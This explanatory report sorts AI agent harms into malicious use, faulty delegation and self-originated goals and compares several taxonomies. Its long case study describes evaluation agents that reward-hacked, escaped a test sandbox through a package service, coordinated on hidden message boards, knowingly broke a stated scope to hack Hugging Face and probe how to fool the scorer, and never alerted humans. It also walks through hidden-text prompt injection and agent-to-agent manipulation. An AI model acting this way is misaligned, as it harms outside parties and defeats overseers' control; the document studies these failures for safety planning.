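# Sorting AI agent harms by source: malicious use, faulty delegation and goals of the agent's own

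## AI agents, societal adaptation and the three sources of harm

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and acts through tools (files, web browsers, accounts, other software) with limited human direction. People use agents to write and run code, answer customers, book travel and send messages. Agents can also use this access to do damage. A person may tell the agent to cause harm, an innocent instruction may leave out something important, or the agent may, at least in principle, pursue an aim that nobody gave it. Researchers and lawyers disagree on whether society should sort the harms by these sources and protect itself against each one differently.

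*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) treats agency as a matter of degree. A system has more agency the more it pursues long-term goals by acting in the world itself, without people intervening or specifying the method. A language model that only returns text has little agency. It gains more when a developer adds scaffolding, meaning extra prompts, a memory, planning routines and access to tools. Counting agents therefore requires a cutoff, and *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses four tests. A product had to work with little oversight, pursue high-level objectives by breaking them into steps, change its surroundings through tools rather than only converse, and handle vague instructions across a range of tasks. In practice this meant at least three tool calls without step-by-step guidance, and write access to a computer. The index also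 required some prominence and public availability, and it listed 30 products at the end of 2025.

In practice, an agent differs from a chatbot in that it can act before a person checks its work. *Acting with AI* (2026), a paper on liability for harm by agents, illustrates this with two requests. A person who asks a model to draft an email reads the draft and decides whether to send it. An agent asked to book the cheapest flight to a conference may search several airlines, enter the payment details and complete the purchase before anyone looks. In August 2026, Axios reported in *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* that an Australian man had asked his AI assistant to book a sold-out fitness class, and that the request led to the country's first known autonomous AI hack.

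### The people behind an agent

Up to four parties can be involved in such an incident. The model developer trains the underlying model and builds its safeguards. The deployer sets the agent running and grants it access. The user gives it a task, and may also be the deployer. The affected third party is whoever the agent harms, often someone with no relationship to the other three. Suppose a shop builds a returns assistant on a model rented from an AI company, a customer asks it to arrange a pickup, and the assistant floods a courier's booking site with requests. The AI company is the developer, the shop is the deployer, the customer is the user and the courier is the third party.

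Terms for the parties who build and run AI systems vary considerably. Chan and colleagues reserve "deployer" for whoever operates a system and serves it to users, as Microsoft does with OpenAI's models. The European Union's AI Act, as *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes it, distinguishes the provider of a general-purpose model, the provider of a system that may incorporate it, and the deployer who uses that system under their own authority. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) uses "operator" for whoever builds and deploys the agent and holds the account with the company that hosts the model.

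However a harm is classified, no single party has all the information about it. According to Chocron and colleagues, the hosting company can see the model's inputs and outputs and the account behind them, but not what the agent does in the outside world, while the victim sees the agent's conduct but not the account. Deployers and developers also have only partial information. Staufer and colleagues give the example of HubSpot, whose platform lets businesses assemble their own agents. HubSpot cannot anticipate every setting in which a business will use an agent, and the business cannot inspect how the underlying model behaves. Control is divided too. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) compares the user to someone who delegates authority to a human representative, except that the developer has already fixed what the agent can do. The person giving orders may also not be the one the agent is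 supposed to serve. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes agents that other people steered into acting against their owners, for instance by destroying files, and leaves open whether the owner, the person who triggered the act or the deploying organisation should be held responsible.

### Adaptation: avoidance, defence and remedy

Much work on AI safety involves changing the model or restricting who gets it. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024, revised January 2025), Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues ask what else society can do. They define adaptation as reducing the expected harm from AI while taking as given which capabilities exist and how widely they have spread. Climate policy has a similar division between cutting emissions, which limits warming, and building flood defences, which reduces the damage from the warming that still happens.

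Their case for adaptation starts with the falling cost of training AI models. Training OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020 took an estimated $4.6 million or more in computing, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of the price. As more people can afford to build a given capability, controlling all of them becomes impractical and, in the authors' view, undesirable. Safeguards also fail, because users find ways around them, small teams can strip them from models whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) are public, and thieves can steal weights that are not. Restrictions can also limit legitimate uses, since a model that knows less virology is less useful to medical students as well as to bioterrorists. The authors still want safeguards alongside adaptation, and say explicitly that adaptation gives developers no licence to release risky systems.

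To show where adaptation can act, "Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI" sets out a causal chain with five steps: development, diffusion, use, initial harm and impact. Its running example is spear phishing, in which a criminal sends deceptive messages tailored to particular people. A company develops a general-purpose model, which becomes available to various users, including a cybercriminal. The criminal uses it to automate messages to the staff of an arms manufacturer. The initial harm occurs if the messages work and the criminal gets into sensitive files. The impact occurs when the criminal sells the files to a foreign state, which copies a weapon or learns to exploit its weaknesses, and people die.

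Measures modify capabilities if they act before development or diffusion, as when a developer trains a model to refuse or cuts off customers who abuse it. Adaptation covers the rest of the chain.

- **Avoidance** acts before the harmful use. The manufacturer could make the names and contact details of its staff harder to find.
- **Defence** takes the use as given and tries to stop the initial harm. The manufacturer could train staff to recognise phishing, flag suspicious emails, and limit sensitive files to a few people who need a colleague's approval to open them.
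- **Remedy** takes the initial harm as given and limits the impact. The manufacturer could keep some false documents among the real ones. Governments could make it less attractive for staff with relevant know-how to work for the foreign buyer, because documents alone are often not enough.

Remedies can be more ordinary. In *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, an essay by one of the paper's authors, the phishing example is a financial scam. Visible law enforcement serves as avoidance, better spam filters as defence, and insurance or compensation for the victims as remedy. An initial harm is an event that would by default leave someone worse off or violate their rights, where "by default" allows that a good enough remedy might make the victim whole.

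Avoidance works through denial or punishment, a distinction Bernardi and colleagues take from military strategy. Denial makes the act harder by limiting access to the resources it requires or to the means of completing it. Punishment deters the act through a credible threat of penalties. Bernardi and colleagues place punishment at the avoidance stage, even though a prison sentence comes long after the crime, because the prospect of the sentence discourages people. Punishment therefore works only on someone who can foresee the penalty and would mind it. Denial doesn't depend on this, and the paper describes limiting the access of either the user or the AI system itself.

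The framework sorts measures by when they act, not by the source of the harm. "Use" covers both deliberate misuse and accidents, though according to a footnote "operation" would be the more general word, since some cases of lost control may have no user. But two of the paper's three worked risks, election manipulation and cyberterrorism, begin with someone who intends harm. We need a way to tell the sources apart to find out whether the same measures suit the others.

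### Two questions that separate the sources

A harm is malicious use if a person intended it and used the agent to bring it about. Intent here has its everyday sense, without the finer grades found in criminal law. The person need not be the deployer. In a prompt injection, an outsider plants instructions in content that an agent reads, such as a web page, and the agent follows them. Chocron and colleagues classify harms by the operator's intent, so they count these hijackings as unintentional harm, though they call the outside attacker the proximate cause. If harms are instead classified by whether *any* person intended them, the same incident is malicious use by the outsider.

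Harm that nobody intended comes from faulty delegation if a reasonable reading of the instructions explains what the agent did. Either someone badly specified a legitimate task, its limits or the access for it, or the agent misread them. Chocron and colleagues give the example of an overbroad mandate such as "resolve all complaints". They also imagine an agent told to reduce customer cancellations, which finds that guilt-laden messages work and escalates to harassment. The company never wanted harassment, but its instruction explains why the agent sent each message.

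The source is a self-originated goal when no reasonable reading of the agent's instructions explains its conduct and it was pursuing an aim that no person gave it. This category is narrower than "misaligned", which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) applies to AI systems whose goals conflict with the intentions of developers, users or society more broadly. An agent that obeys a criminal is misaligned in this sense because its goal conflicts with society's intentions, but that goal came from the criminal.

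Researchers already apply something like the second question to real transcripts. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) sets out checks for agents that operate a computer. One is whether the instruction asked for the harm, or implied it so strongly that the agent had no reasonable alternative. Another examines the agent's written reasoning to separate harm it planned from harm it caused by accident while doing a benign task. Accidental harm of that kind belongs with faulty delegation. Planned harm doesn't always come from a goal of the agent's own, because an agent can plan a harmful step towards a goal its user set. This makes the fitness class case hard to classify. The man wanted a place in the class, but hardly anyone would read his request as permission to hack. Judged by where the goal came from, the case is faulty delegation, and the fault is that nobody thought to state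 a limit. Someone who gives more weight to the choice of means could reasonably classify it differently.

### One wiped database, three histories

Suppose a furniture retailer finds on a Monday morning that its customer database is empty. The server log shows that an agent with a valid password deleted everything at 3 a.m. Bernardi and colleagues note that in accidents it is partly a matter of choice which event to call the initial harm. Here, it is the deletion. The impact is the same whatever the cause: orders the firm cannot deliver, refunds it cannot match to anyone, and customers who go elsewhere.

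In one version, a dismissed employee who still has a working login directs an agent to find and destroy the customer database. In another, a manager worried about the hosting bill asks an agent to "clean up storage" and gives it administrator access because that is quicker than choosing folders. The agent deletes the largest files that nobody has opened lately, which happen to hold the customer records. In the last, an agent whose only task is drafting delivery schedules deletes the records to make room for a second copy of itself, which nobody asked for and which doesn't help with the schedules.

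| | Ex-employee: malicious use | Manager: faulty delegation | Scheduling agent: self-originated goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoidance by denial | Cancel logins on the day people leave | Open only named folders to the agent; state what must stay | Give the agent no route to the database at all |
| Avoidance by punishment | Prosecution and a claim for damages | Little effect on a manager who foresees no harm; liability may make the firm more careful | No human culprit to deter; penalties can reach only the deployer or developer |
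| Defence | A second employee must approve mass deletions | The agent lists what it will delete and waits for the manager's yes | The database blocks mass deletion without a key that the agent cannot obtain |
| Remedy | Change passwords, restore the data, trace and sue the culprit | Restore the data, narrow the task and the access | Stop the agent and any copies, then restore the data and alert the developer |

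The confirmation prompt is the clearest example of how a measure's usefulness can depend on the source of harm. It works for the manager, who wants to keep the records and would say no on seeing them listed, but not against the ex-employee, who would say yes. With the scheduling agent, the prompt helps only if the agent cannot bypass it to delete the files, which is why the lock has to be in the database. Even for the manager, the prompt's usefulness depends heavily on the product. Staufer and colleagues found that agents for software developers asked for confirmation before sensitive steps such as editing files or running commands, whereas some browser agents asked only before high-risk steps such as logins and payments. Twenty of the 30 products had a documented way to pause or stop the agent, and four that could run autonomously had none.

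Clearer instructions would also help in only some cases. They might have been enough to save the manager's data, but they would not have stopped the ex-employee, whose instructions were already clear. Better wording of the scheduling task probably would not have helped either, because the deletion had nothing to do with the schedules.

The remedies differ mainly in what the firm must do before it can safely restore the data. After the manager's mistake, it can restore a backup as soon as it has withdrawn the agent's access, and the manager can explain what the agent was supposed to do. The ex-employee may return, so the firm must change the passwords first. The scheduling agent may still be running, possibly in more than one place, so the firm must first stop it. Chan and colleagues warn that stopping an agent can also mean stopping any sub-agents it has created, and wrote in 2024 that no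 method existed for determining when an agent had created one.

The company hosting the model could also respond once it knows the account. Chocron and colleagues say it could warn the operator, or throttle, suspend or terminate the deployment. A warning is probably enough for the manager. Suspension stops the ex-employee until they open another account. Closing the retailer's account would protect the retailer from the scheduling agent. But if the agent's aim comes from the model, other customers are running the same model, and only its developer can fix it.

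On Monday morning the retailer doesn't know which of the three histories happened. It has a valid password and a deletion command in the log, which fit all three, and it has to decide whether to restore the data before it can tell whether a person or an agent will try to delete it again.

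## The July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion and the dispute over its cause

In July 2026, an intruder got into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and moved through them over a weekend. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, Hugging Face used its own AI agents to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events. It concluded that an autonomous AI agent had carried out the entire attack, but it didn't know whose agent it was. The company reported the intrusion to law enforcement without having a suspect, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

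On 21 July OpenAI announced that the agents were its own and that they had been taking a test. In a technical report on 26 August, OpenAI said the agents had run code on 41 of the server processes that handle users' datasets, taken production credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face had said in its July disclosure that it found no sign that the agents had altered its public models.

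The agents first extracted secrets from Hugging Face's servers early on 11 July, and Hugging Face locked them out on the 13th. Nobody connected them to OpenAI until the 20th. On 17 July, OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July, an alert about agents attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure led to an investigation that found stolen Hugging Face credentials in an outside storage account. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials after the attack.

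### The test and the way out

The test was ExploitGym, a benchmark (a standard set of tasks) that measures how well AI agents can attack software. Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026) built it from 898 real flaws in programs including the Linux kernel and the JavaScript engine used in Chrome-type browsers. The agent receives a known flaw and an input that triggers it, and must turn these into an attack that runs code without permission. It proves success by retrieving a hidden string, the "flag".

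OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already available to customers, and an internal research model that it had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. To measure the most the models could do, OpenAI ran them without the filters its products use to block dangerous hacking requests. It had also made the models less likely to refuse such requests.

The fullest outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR evaluates AI models, and two of its staff worked at OpenAI's offices for six days with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning. They used GPT-5.6 Sol agents for most of the reading and acknowledge this as a weakness, because those agents made mistakes and the same model had taken part in the attack.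 OpenAI could also redact the published text, though METR reports no important redactions beyond those it marked.

METR attributes about 95% of the agents in the attack to the research model. They were instructed to use only the assigned flaw and warned that any other approach would fail, but some tasks were impossible because the assigned flaw could not be exploited. The agents had no direct internet access, only an internal service for installing software packages. Agents stuck on impossible tasks began probing this service, noticed other agents using it, and found that they could leave one another messages there. Roughly 1,200 agents joined this improvised message board and posted more than 70,000 messages and files. Agents also used a previously unknown flaw in the service to reach the internet, where they found Hugging Face credentials that users had accidentally exposed. They combined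 these credentials with weaknesses in Hugging Face's systems to break in. About 700 agents took part in the attack.

### Why some accounts begin in May

Some accounts trace the intrusion back to May, including CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*. OpenAI's chronology is consistent with both May and July.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8–13 May | During training, agents with tasks they cannot complete probe the package service and start leaving notes for one another |
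| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the service; others, in unrelated work, use exposed credentials to create a repository on Hugging Face |
| 26 June | Agents taking ExploitGym gain administrator rights over the service |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 4–7 July | Heavy agent traffic brings the service down; OpenAI rebuilds it and resumes its cyber tests |
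| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and set up new message boards |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems |

OpenAI found no evidence connecting the Hugging Face activity of 26 May with the July intrusion. What happened in May still matters to the question of cause, because the research model was trained while agents had the first message board and unintended internet access, and so had already had practice by July.

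### What OpenAI and METR found about the cause

OpenAI describes the agents' actions as an unintended by-product of their attempts to solve the evaluation. It blames an unusual combination of impossible tasks, the agents' persistence and messages from other agents, on top of a habit of reward hacking. Reward hacking means earning the reward in training without doing the task as its designers intended.

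Two training episodes illustrate how the habit formed. One agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It got into the environment that held the original, copied the program into its answer, and received a reward. Another agent had to publish a post with a particular timestamp on a local test site, but the site offered no way to set the time. The agent gave itself administrator rights over the machine, changed the time directly, and was also rewarded. Nobody had meant to teach either behavior, and OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common over one of the training runs that produced the research model.

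Persistence made the problem worse, because the longer an agent could work, the more likely it was to end up on the message board. The 198 tasks that no model had ever solved were 22% of the 898 tasks, but 93% of those that agents discussed there. OpenAI had trained its models to share work through an official collaboration tool, and believes they carried the habit over to channels that nobody had provided.

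In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) described agents breaking in to obtain the test solutions, but METR found a different motive. The agents had worked out how to compute the flags within hours of setting up the board. They held back from submitting them because they had read the ExploitGym paper, in which a second check examines the transcript to see whether the agent used the assigned flaw. According to METR, they attacked Hugging Face largely to find clues about how the scorer worked and how to fool it. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never implemented the second check, so the agents could have had full marks by submitting the flags they had already computed.

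METR analyzed 100 agents that joined at the busiest hour and classified around 60% as mainly trying to understand or reach the scorer, and roughly 30% as mainly trying to find solutions or other agents' transcripts. METR did not check these classifications closely and thinks the two motives often overlap. The difference matters for designing a scorer, but less for sorting the harm, because in both cases the agents were trying to pass the test.

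It matters more whether the agents knew they were breaking the rules, and the transcripts show that some did. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another noted that the attack was out of scope, then reasoned that it should continue because the task was impossible and its peers were doing it. METR's search found a handful of agents that considered alerting a human, but none that did. This evidence contradicts a July report in Fortune (2026) that the models may not even have considered the work cheating. Fortune also quoted Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things". He may well be right about the lack of destructive intent. One agent decided on ethical grounds not to reboot or delete Hugging Face's machines, though it went on using stolen credentials.

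### Whether OpenAI could have foreseen it

Earlier models had captured flags on ExploitGym in ways the test's designers did not intend. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags but used the assigned flaw for only 120, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview captured 226 but used the assigned flaw for 157. In the other cases, the agent usually came across a more useful flaw near the assigned one. More rarely, it concluded that the assigned flaw would not work and looked for an entirely new way in.

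Voss (2026), in *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?*, overstates these results in arguing that OpenAI, whose researchers co-wrote the paper, had predicted the July behaviour. The extra flags came from other flaws in the software that the agents had been told to attack, and cheating inside a test is very different from breaking out of it. Still, the July intrusion began with the rarer pattern, in which an agent gives up on the assigned flaw and searches elsewhere. Voss also points out that when the researchers turned OpenAI's default filters back on, the filters blocked every exploit attempt by GPT-5.5. OpenAI therefore had good evidence that it was removing an effective barrier. It could hardly have measured the models' full ability with the filters on, but it could have compensated with a stronger enclosure.

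OpenAI's own alerts are better evidence of foreseeability than the paper. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises the technical report as a record of warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. On 27 June responders traced suspicious network scanning to an ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were using the package service as a message board and a way to reach other systems. On 5 July they found that agents had gained administrator control of the service. OpenAI fixed the flaws it knew of and restarted its cyber tests two days later. OpenAI maintains that its incident response leaders did not yet grasp the significance of the message board, but concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Although a break-in at Hugging Face in particular would have been hard to predict, OpenAI could have predicted another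 attempt to get out through the package service.

### Which source of harm?

Hardly anyone treats the intrusion as malicious use. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent, and no person is known to have wanted the break-in, whether or not it violated computer-misuse law. The dispute is over how to describe an unintended harm.

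*The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) collected experts' reactions the day after OpenAI's announcement. Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, rejected the word "rogue." "It was asked to do something, and it did it," he said, adding that it had cheated. On that view, the case is faulty delegation, because OpenAI supplied the goal and the agents pursued it by means that OpenAI should have ruled out or made impossible. Later evidence supports Woodward on the goal, but it also shows that OpenAI's instructions did rule out those means. Clearer wording would probably have changed little, because agents restated the limit in their own reasoning and went past it. OpenAI's mistakes lay more in the impossible tasks, the access it gave the agents, and the training that had rewarded workarounds.

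Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, accepted the word "rogue" if it meant behaviour far beyond what OpenAI intended, rather than malicious goals of the model's own. In his view, breaking into an outside firm's systems was clearly an unacceptable way to complete the task. His reading fits the transcripts best, and it raises the same problem as the fitness class booking, because people supplied the goal but no reasonable reading of their instructions permits the means. Judged by the goal, both cases are faulty delegation, but in the intrusion the person delegating had stated the limit and the agent disregarded it.

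Stephen Casper of Harvard and Joshua Saxe, a co-founder of the security start-up Abundant Security, focused on how OpenAI contained the agents. Saxe considered the testing itself normal but thought OpenAI should have cut the test environment off from the outside world. Casper was surprised that OpenAI had only just added monitoring that looks at an agent's whole sequence of actions rather than each step separately. An OpenAI employee told Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, that the company did not monitor models under evaluation by default. OpenAI has since calculated that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. On this reading, the fault is again one of delegation, because OpenAI gave the agents more access than it realised. But a sealed environment would also contain an agent directed by a criminal or one with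 goals of its own, so the case for sealing it doesn't depend on which explanation is correct.

The best evidence that the agents had a goal of their own comes from how they treated one another. METR found agents that risked or gave up their own tasks to gather information for the rest. Some volunteered to crash the software they were supposed to attack, knowing that they would probably never get it back. One agent, considering such a request, reasoned, "We should obey collective." Nobody at OpenAI had asked for this, and an instruction to complete a task can't reasonably mean sacrificing it for other agents' tasks. But OpenAI had trained the research model to collaborate, the experiments served the shared purpose of passing the test, and some volunteers believed that they had already spoiled their own chances. Of the 100 agents METR classified, 97 showed an interest in the scorer and only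 21 in helping their peers. Faulty delegation therefore explains most of the attack, but it explains the sacrifices least well.

Anthropic has had comparable incidents. *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* (Tuquero, 2026) reports the company's disclosure that its models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three other organisations on three occasions. How to classify these incidents depends on what the models had reason to think they were attacking. A misconfigured test can leave a model connected to the internet when its testers believe it is sealed off. If the model then mistakes a real company for a practice target, the error lies in the access it was given, and the case is clearly faulty delegation. If the model recognises that the systems belong to an outsider and continues anyway, the case is as hard to classify as the Hugging Face intrusion.

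## The case for sorting harms by source, and the rival classifications

The basic argument for sorting harms by source is that a protective measure works by acting on something that leads to the harm, so a measure aimed at the wrong cause fails even if it works as designed. For example, an accurate list of targets would probably stop a model that mistakes a real company for a practice target, but not one that knows it is attacking an outsider and carries on.

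Researchers at Google DeepMind organise their safety plans around this idea. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) groups risks partly by which actor, if any, has bad intent, because measures against bad people differ greatly from measures against bad AI. To keep dangerous capabilities away from bad people, the developer guards the model's weights from theft, trains the model to refuse harmful requests, and limits powerful models to vetted users. These measures don't help much if the AI system itself is the adversary. The developer then needs better oversight during training and, in case that fails, has to treat the system as an untrusted insider with restricted access. An honest mistake involves no adversary, so ordinary engineering practices help a lot, such as testing, releasing in stages, and checking that an action is safe before the system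 takes it.

A measure aimed at the wrong source can also make things worse. Shah and colleagues list more capable AI among the remedies for mistakes, but a more capable agent also makes fewer mistakes when it works for a criminal. Similarly, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many current techniques for alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people want them to, plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse. Someone who counted misuse and misalignment as a single risk would miss this trade-off. Their argument concerns future systems with general intelligence, and they think alignment without this side effect is possible in principle.

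The argument for sorting by source is weaker for measures that act on several causes, such as monitoring and access control, which appear in DeepMind's plans against both bad users and bad AI. It is also weaker during an emergency, when a firm whose database has been wiped has to act before it knows the cause. Sorting is most useful beforehand, when a planner can check whether anything protects against each source.

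### What the main classifications sort by

Two papers from 2023 anticipated much of the current debate. Critch and Russell classified societal-scale risks by whose actions led to the harm, whether those actors were united and whether they acted deliberately. Hendrycks and colleagues divided catastrophic risks into malicious use, AI races, organisational failures and rogue AI.

Shah and colleagues sort harms into four areas. In misuse, a user intentionally has the system cause harm against the developer's wishes. In misalignment, the system knowingly causes harm that the developer didn't intend. In a mistake, the system causes such harm unknowingly, as when an agent running a power grid overloads a line that it doesn't know needs maintenance. Structural risks arise from interactions among many people, organisations or AI systems, and changing one person's behaviour or one system's alignment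 would not have prevented the harm.

DeepMind therefore distinguishes misalignment from mistakes by what the agent knew, not by where its goal came from. This test reclassifies the Hugging Face intrusion as misalignment because some agents knew they were breaking the rules, even though people supplied the goal. DeepMind uses "knowing" very broadly, to include even a model that training has led to sincerely believe that a harmful action is good. Still, DeepMind's test identifies what was most worrying about the intrusion better than a test based only on the origin of the goal.

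DeepMind's priorities are harder to apply to everyday agents. Its paper covers only harm severe enough to affect humanity significantly, and it sets mistakes aside because standard safety practice has already made human mistakes on that scale extremely unlikely. That reasoning doesn't show that mistakes matter less when the harm is much smaller, such as a retailer losing its customer records.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has three categories: malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malfunctions are cases where AI systems fail or operate outside intended parameters, according to a summary on the law-firm blog Inside Privacy, *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. The International Institute for Sustainable Development's summary, *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, lists both unreliable systems and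 possible loss of control under malfunctions. An agent that misreads a request and an agent with its own aims therefore fall into the same category. That may be reasonable in a broad survey for governments, but it gives a company choosing safeguards one category for two quite different problems.

The MIT AI Risk Repository separates questions that the other schemes combine. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Risk Repository*, collected risks from existing frameworks, and by the March 2026 version they had 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks. They code each risk on three axes:

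- **Entity:** a human, an AI system, or "other".
- **Intent:** intentional if the harm is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, unintentional if it is unexpected, or "other" if the source leaves this unclear.
- **Timing:** before deployment, after deployment, or "other".

Classifying harms by entity and intent can split faulty delegation into badly written instructions, which are a human's unintentional act, and misread instructions, which are the AI's. The two need different fixes. But this classification counts any harm the agent expects as intentional, even if the agent doesn't want it. It therefore groups an agent that accepts foreseen damage for the sake of its user's task with one pursuing an aim of its own. Sorting by source also leaves out timing, which affects which safeguards can work. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a research model that OpenAI had not released,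 so safeguards that begin at release would not have stopped them.

Slattery and colleagues could code 1,480 of the risks, or 86%, on these axes. On the entity axis, 21% of the coded risks fell under "other", which covers harm from the interaction of people and AI as well as unclear descriptions. The remaining 79% were attributed to a human or an AI system alone. These percentages count entries in published frameworks, so they reflect how researchers write about risk rather than how often each kind of harm happens. They probably also overstate how often harm has a single cause, because many risks emerge from interactions that, as the team notes, existing frameworks rarely theorise.

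Researchers at MIT use language models to apply the same axes to reports of real incidents in the public AI Incident Database. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Incident Timeline* shows that a rising proportion of incidents are caused intentionally. It also attributes around half of all reported incidents to systems that generate images, video or voices, so the trend may reflect fraud and fakes more than agents.

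It is still uncertain how consistently people can apply the axes. For the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts independently classified ten incidents, then discussed their disagreements and agreed on final labels. All eight language models in the pilot matched the final causal labels more often than the experts had initially matched each other. This is encouraging about the models, but the baseline is easy to beat if the experts often disagreed. Reviewers and models had to choose a single answer each time. The initiative suggests that future versions could instead score how relevant each category is, which would better suit incidents with several causes.

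Chocron and colleagues divide harms by whether the operator wanted them. They sort intentional harms by target (computer systems, individuals, groups, shared resources and other AI systems) and unintentional harms by whether the failure began with the operator, the agent or the environment. In an operator-side failure, someone might misconfigure a price-monitoring agent so that it sends millions of queries an hour to another company's service. Agent-side failures include misread goals and harmful intermediate objectives. Environment-side failures begin with something the agent reads. OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face appear at the far end of unintentional harm, in the same half of the taxonomy as honest mistakes.

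This division suits Chocron and colleagues, who are designing a way to trace agents to the accounts behind them. An operator with nothing to hide will not strip out the markers that an investigator plants, so a simple method is enough. But this is true only if nobody else is resisting the investigation. An agent with an aim of its own might resist it, and the two-way split has no separate category for an adversary that isn't a person.

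*Benchmarking the Robustness of Agentic Systems to Adversarially-Induced Harmful Behaviors* (Nöther, Singla and Radanovic, 2025) sorts harms by the type of act, such as removing files without permission or buying things the user hasn't authorised, rather than by intent or source. This suits a test, where the examiner only needs to see whether the act happened. It doesn't help anyone choose a remedy, because a vengeful ex-employee, a careless manager and a misaligned agent can all delete the same files. *AgentDoG* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, classifies the source of a risk, the way the agent fails and the resulting harm on separate axes. It criticises lists that put prompt injection beside unauthorised access, since one is a cause and the other a result.

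### Four cases under five schemes

The table applies the schemes' definitions to four cases. The clean-up is the case in which the furniture retailer lost its customer records. In the last case, an agent assigned to summarise reports rents extra servers that it doesn't need for the summaries. Chocron and colleagues classify prompt injection themselves, but most of the other entries are inferred from the definitions.

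| Scheme | Cyberattack ordered by a user | Over-broad clean-up | Prompt injection | Unrequested servers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three sources of harm | Malicious use | Faulty delegation | Malicious use by the outsider, often with faulty delegation | Self-originated goal |
| Shah and colleagues | Misuse | Mistake, or misalignment if the agent knew the developer would not want the deletion | Not misuse by the user; closest to a mistake, but with an adversary | Misalignment if the agent knew the developer didn't intend it |
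| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Malicious use | Malfunction, though the agent may have done as it was told | Malicious use and malfunction | Malfunction |
| Slattery and colleagues | Human, intentional | Human, unintentional | Human, intentional; or "other" | AI, intentional |
| Chocron and colleagues | Intentional, against a computer system | Unintentional, operator-side | Unintentional, environment-side | Unintentional, agent-side |

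Every scheme classifies the ordered cyberattack as someone's deliberate act, and the schemes differ mostly in detail on the clean-up. They differ more on the servers, because only some of them have a category for an agent's own aims. Prompt injection doesn't fit neatly into any of the schemes.

### Prompt injection: a malicious outsider and an innocent user

Suppose a wedding caterer asks an agent to go through the firm's inbox and pay the invoices due that week. One invoice contains white text on a white background, with new bank details for a supplier and a request to forward the client list to an outside address. The agent treats the hidden text as instructions, pays the wrong account and sends the list.

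Three conditions were each necessary for the money to be taken. An outsider wanted the money and the list. The caterer had given one agent access to unscreened mail and client records, along with the power to pay. The agent mistook a document it was supposed to process for an order it was supposed to follow.

A person intended the harm, so by that test this is malicious use. But many measures against malicious use are designed for cases where the person giving the agent its task intends the harm. Vetting customers would not have helped, since the caterer would have passed. Suspending the account would punish the victim. Training the model to refuse harmful requests does little here, because paying invoices and forwarding lists look like normal office work. Prosecution could deter the outsider, but only if the police can find them, and the hosting company's records lead to the caterer. Chocron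 and colleagues accept this consequence of their scheme, in which the operator's account remains responsible for the session.

The caterer can use only the protections for faulty delegation. The firm could restrict the agent to paying account numbers already on file, or let one agent read the mail and another make payments. A confirmation prompt might also work, as it would for the retailer's manager, if the caterer noticed the changed details. So the case needs both deterrence aimed at a criminal and access limits designed for an honest user, and a planner who filed it under one heading could easily miss one of them.

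Attackers can also reach an agent in several ways. *AgentDoG* distinguishes direct injection, where the malicious text is inside an otherwise harmless request from the user, from indirect injection through web pages, documents or screenshots. An attacker may also tamper with a tool's description or output. The user can be innocent in all of these cases, but different people are in a position to prevent them. The caterer controls which mail the agent reads, but probably can't inspect a tool that another company maintains.

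The chain gets longer when agents work in teams. Nöther and colleagues instructed one agent in a team to keep playing its normal role while manipulating the others into a harmful act. These attacks succeeded 40% to 90% of the time, depending on the model, and worked much better than prompt injection. An injection could also corrupt that first agent. The agent that does the damage may then have read only a message from another agent, never the poisoned document. An investigator who looked at that agent alone might conclude that nobody had told it to cause harm, and suspect that it had a goal of its own.

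### The rule of the dominant cause

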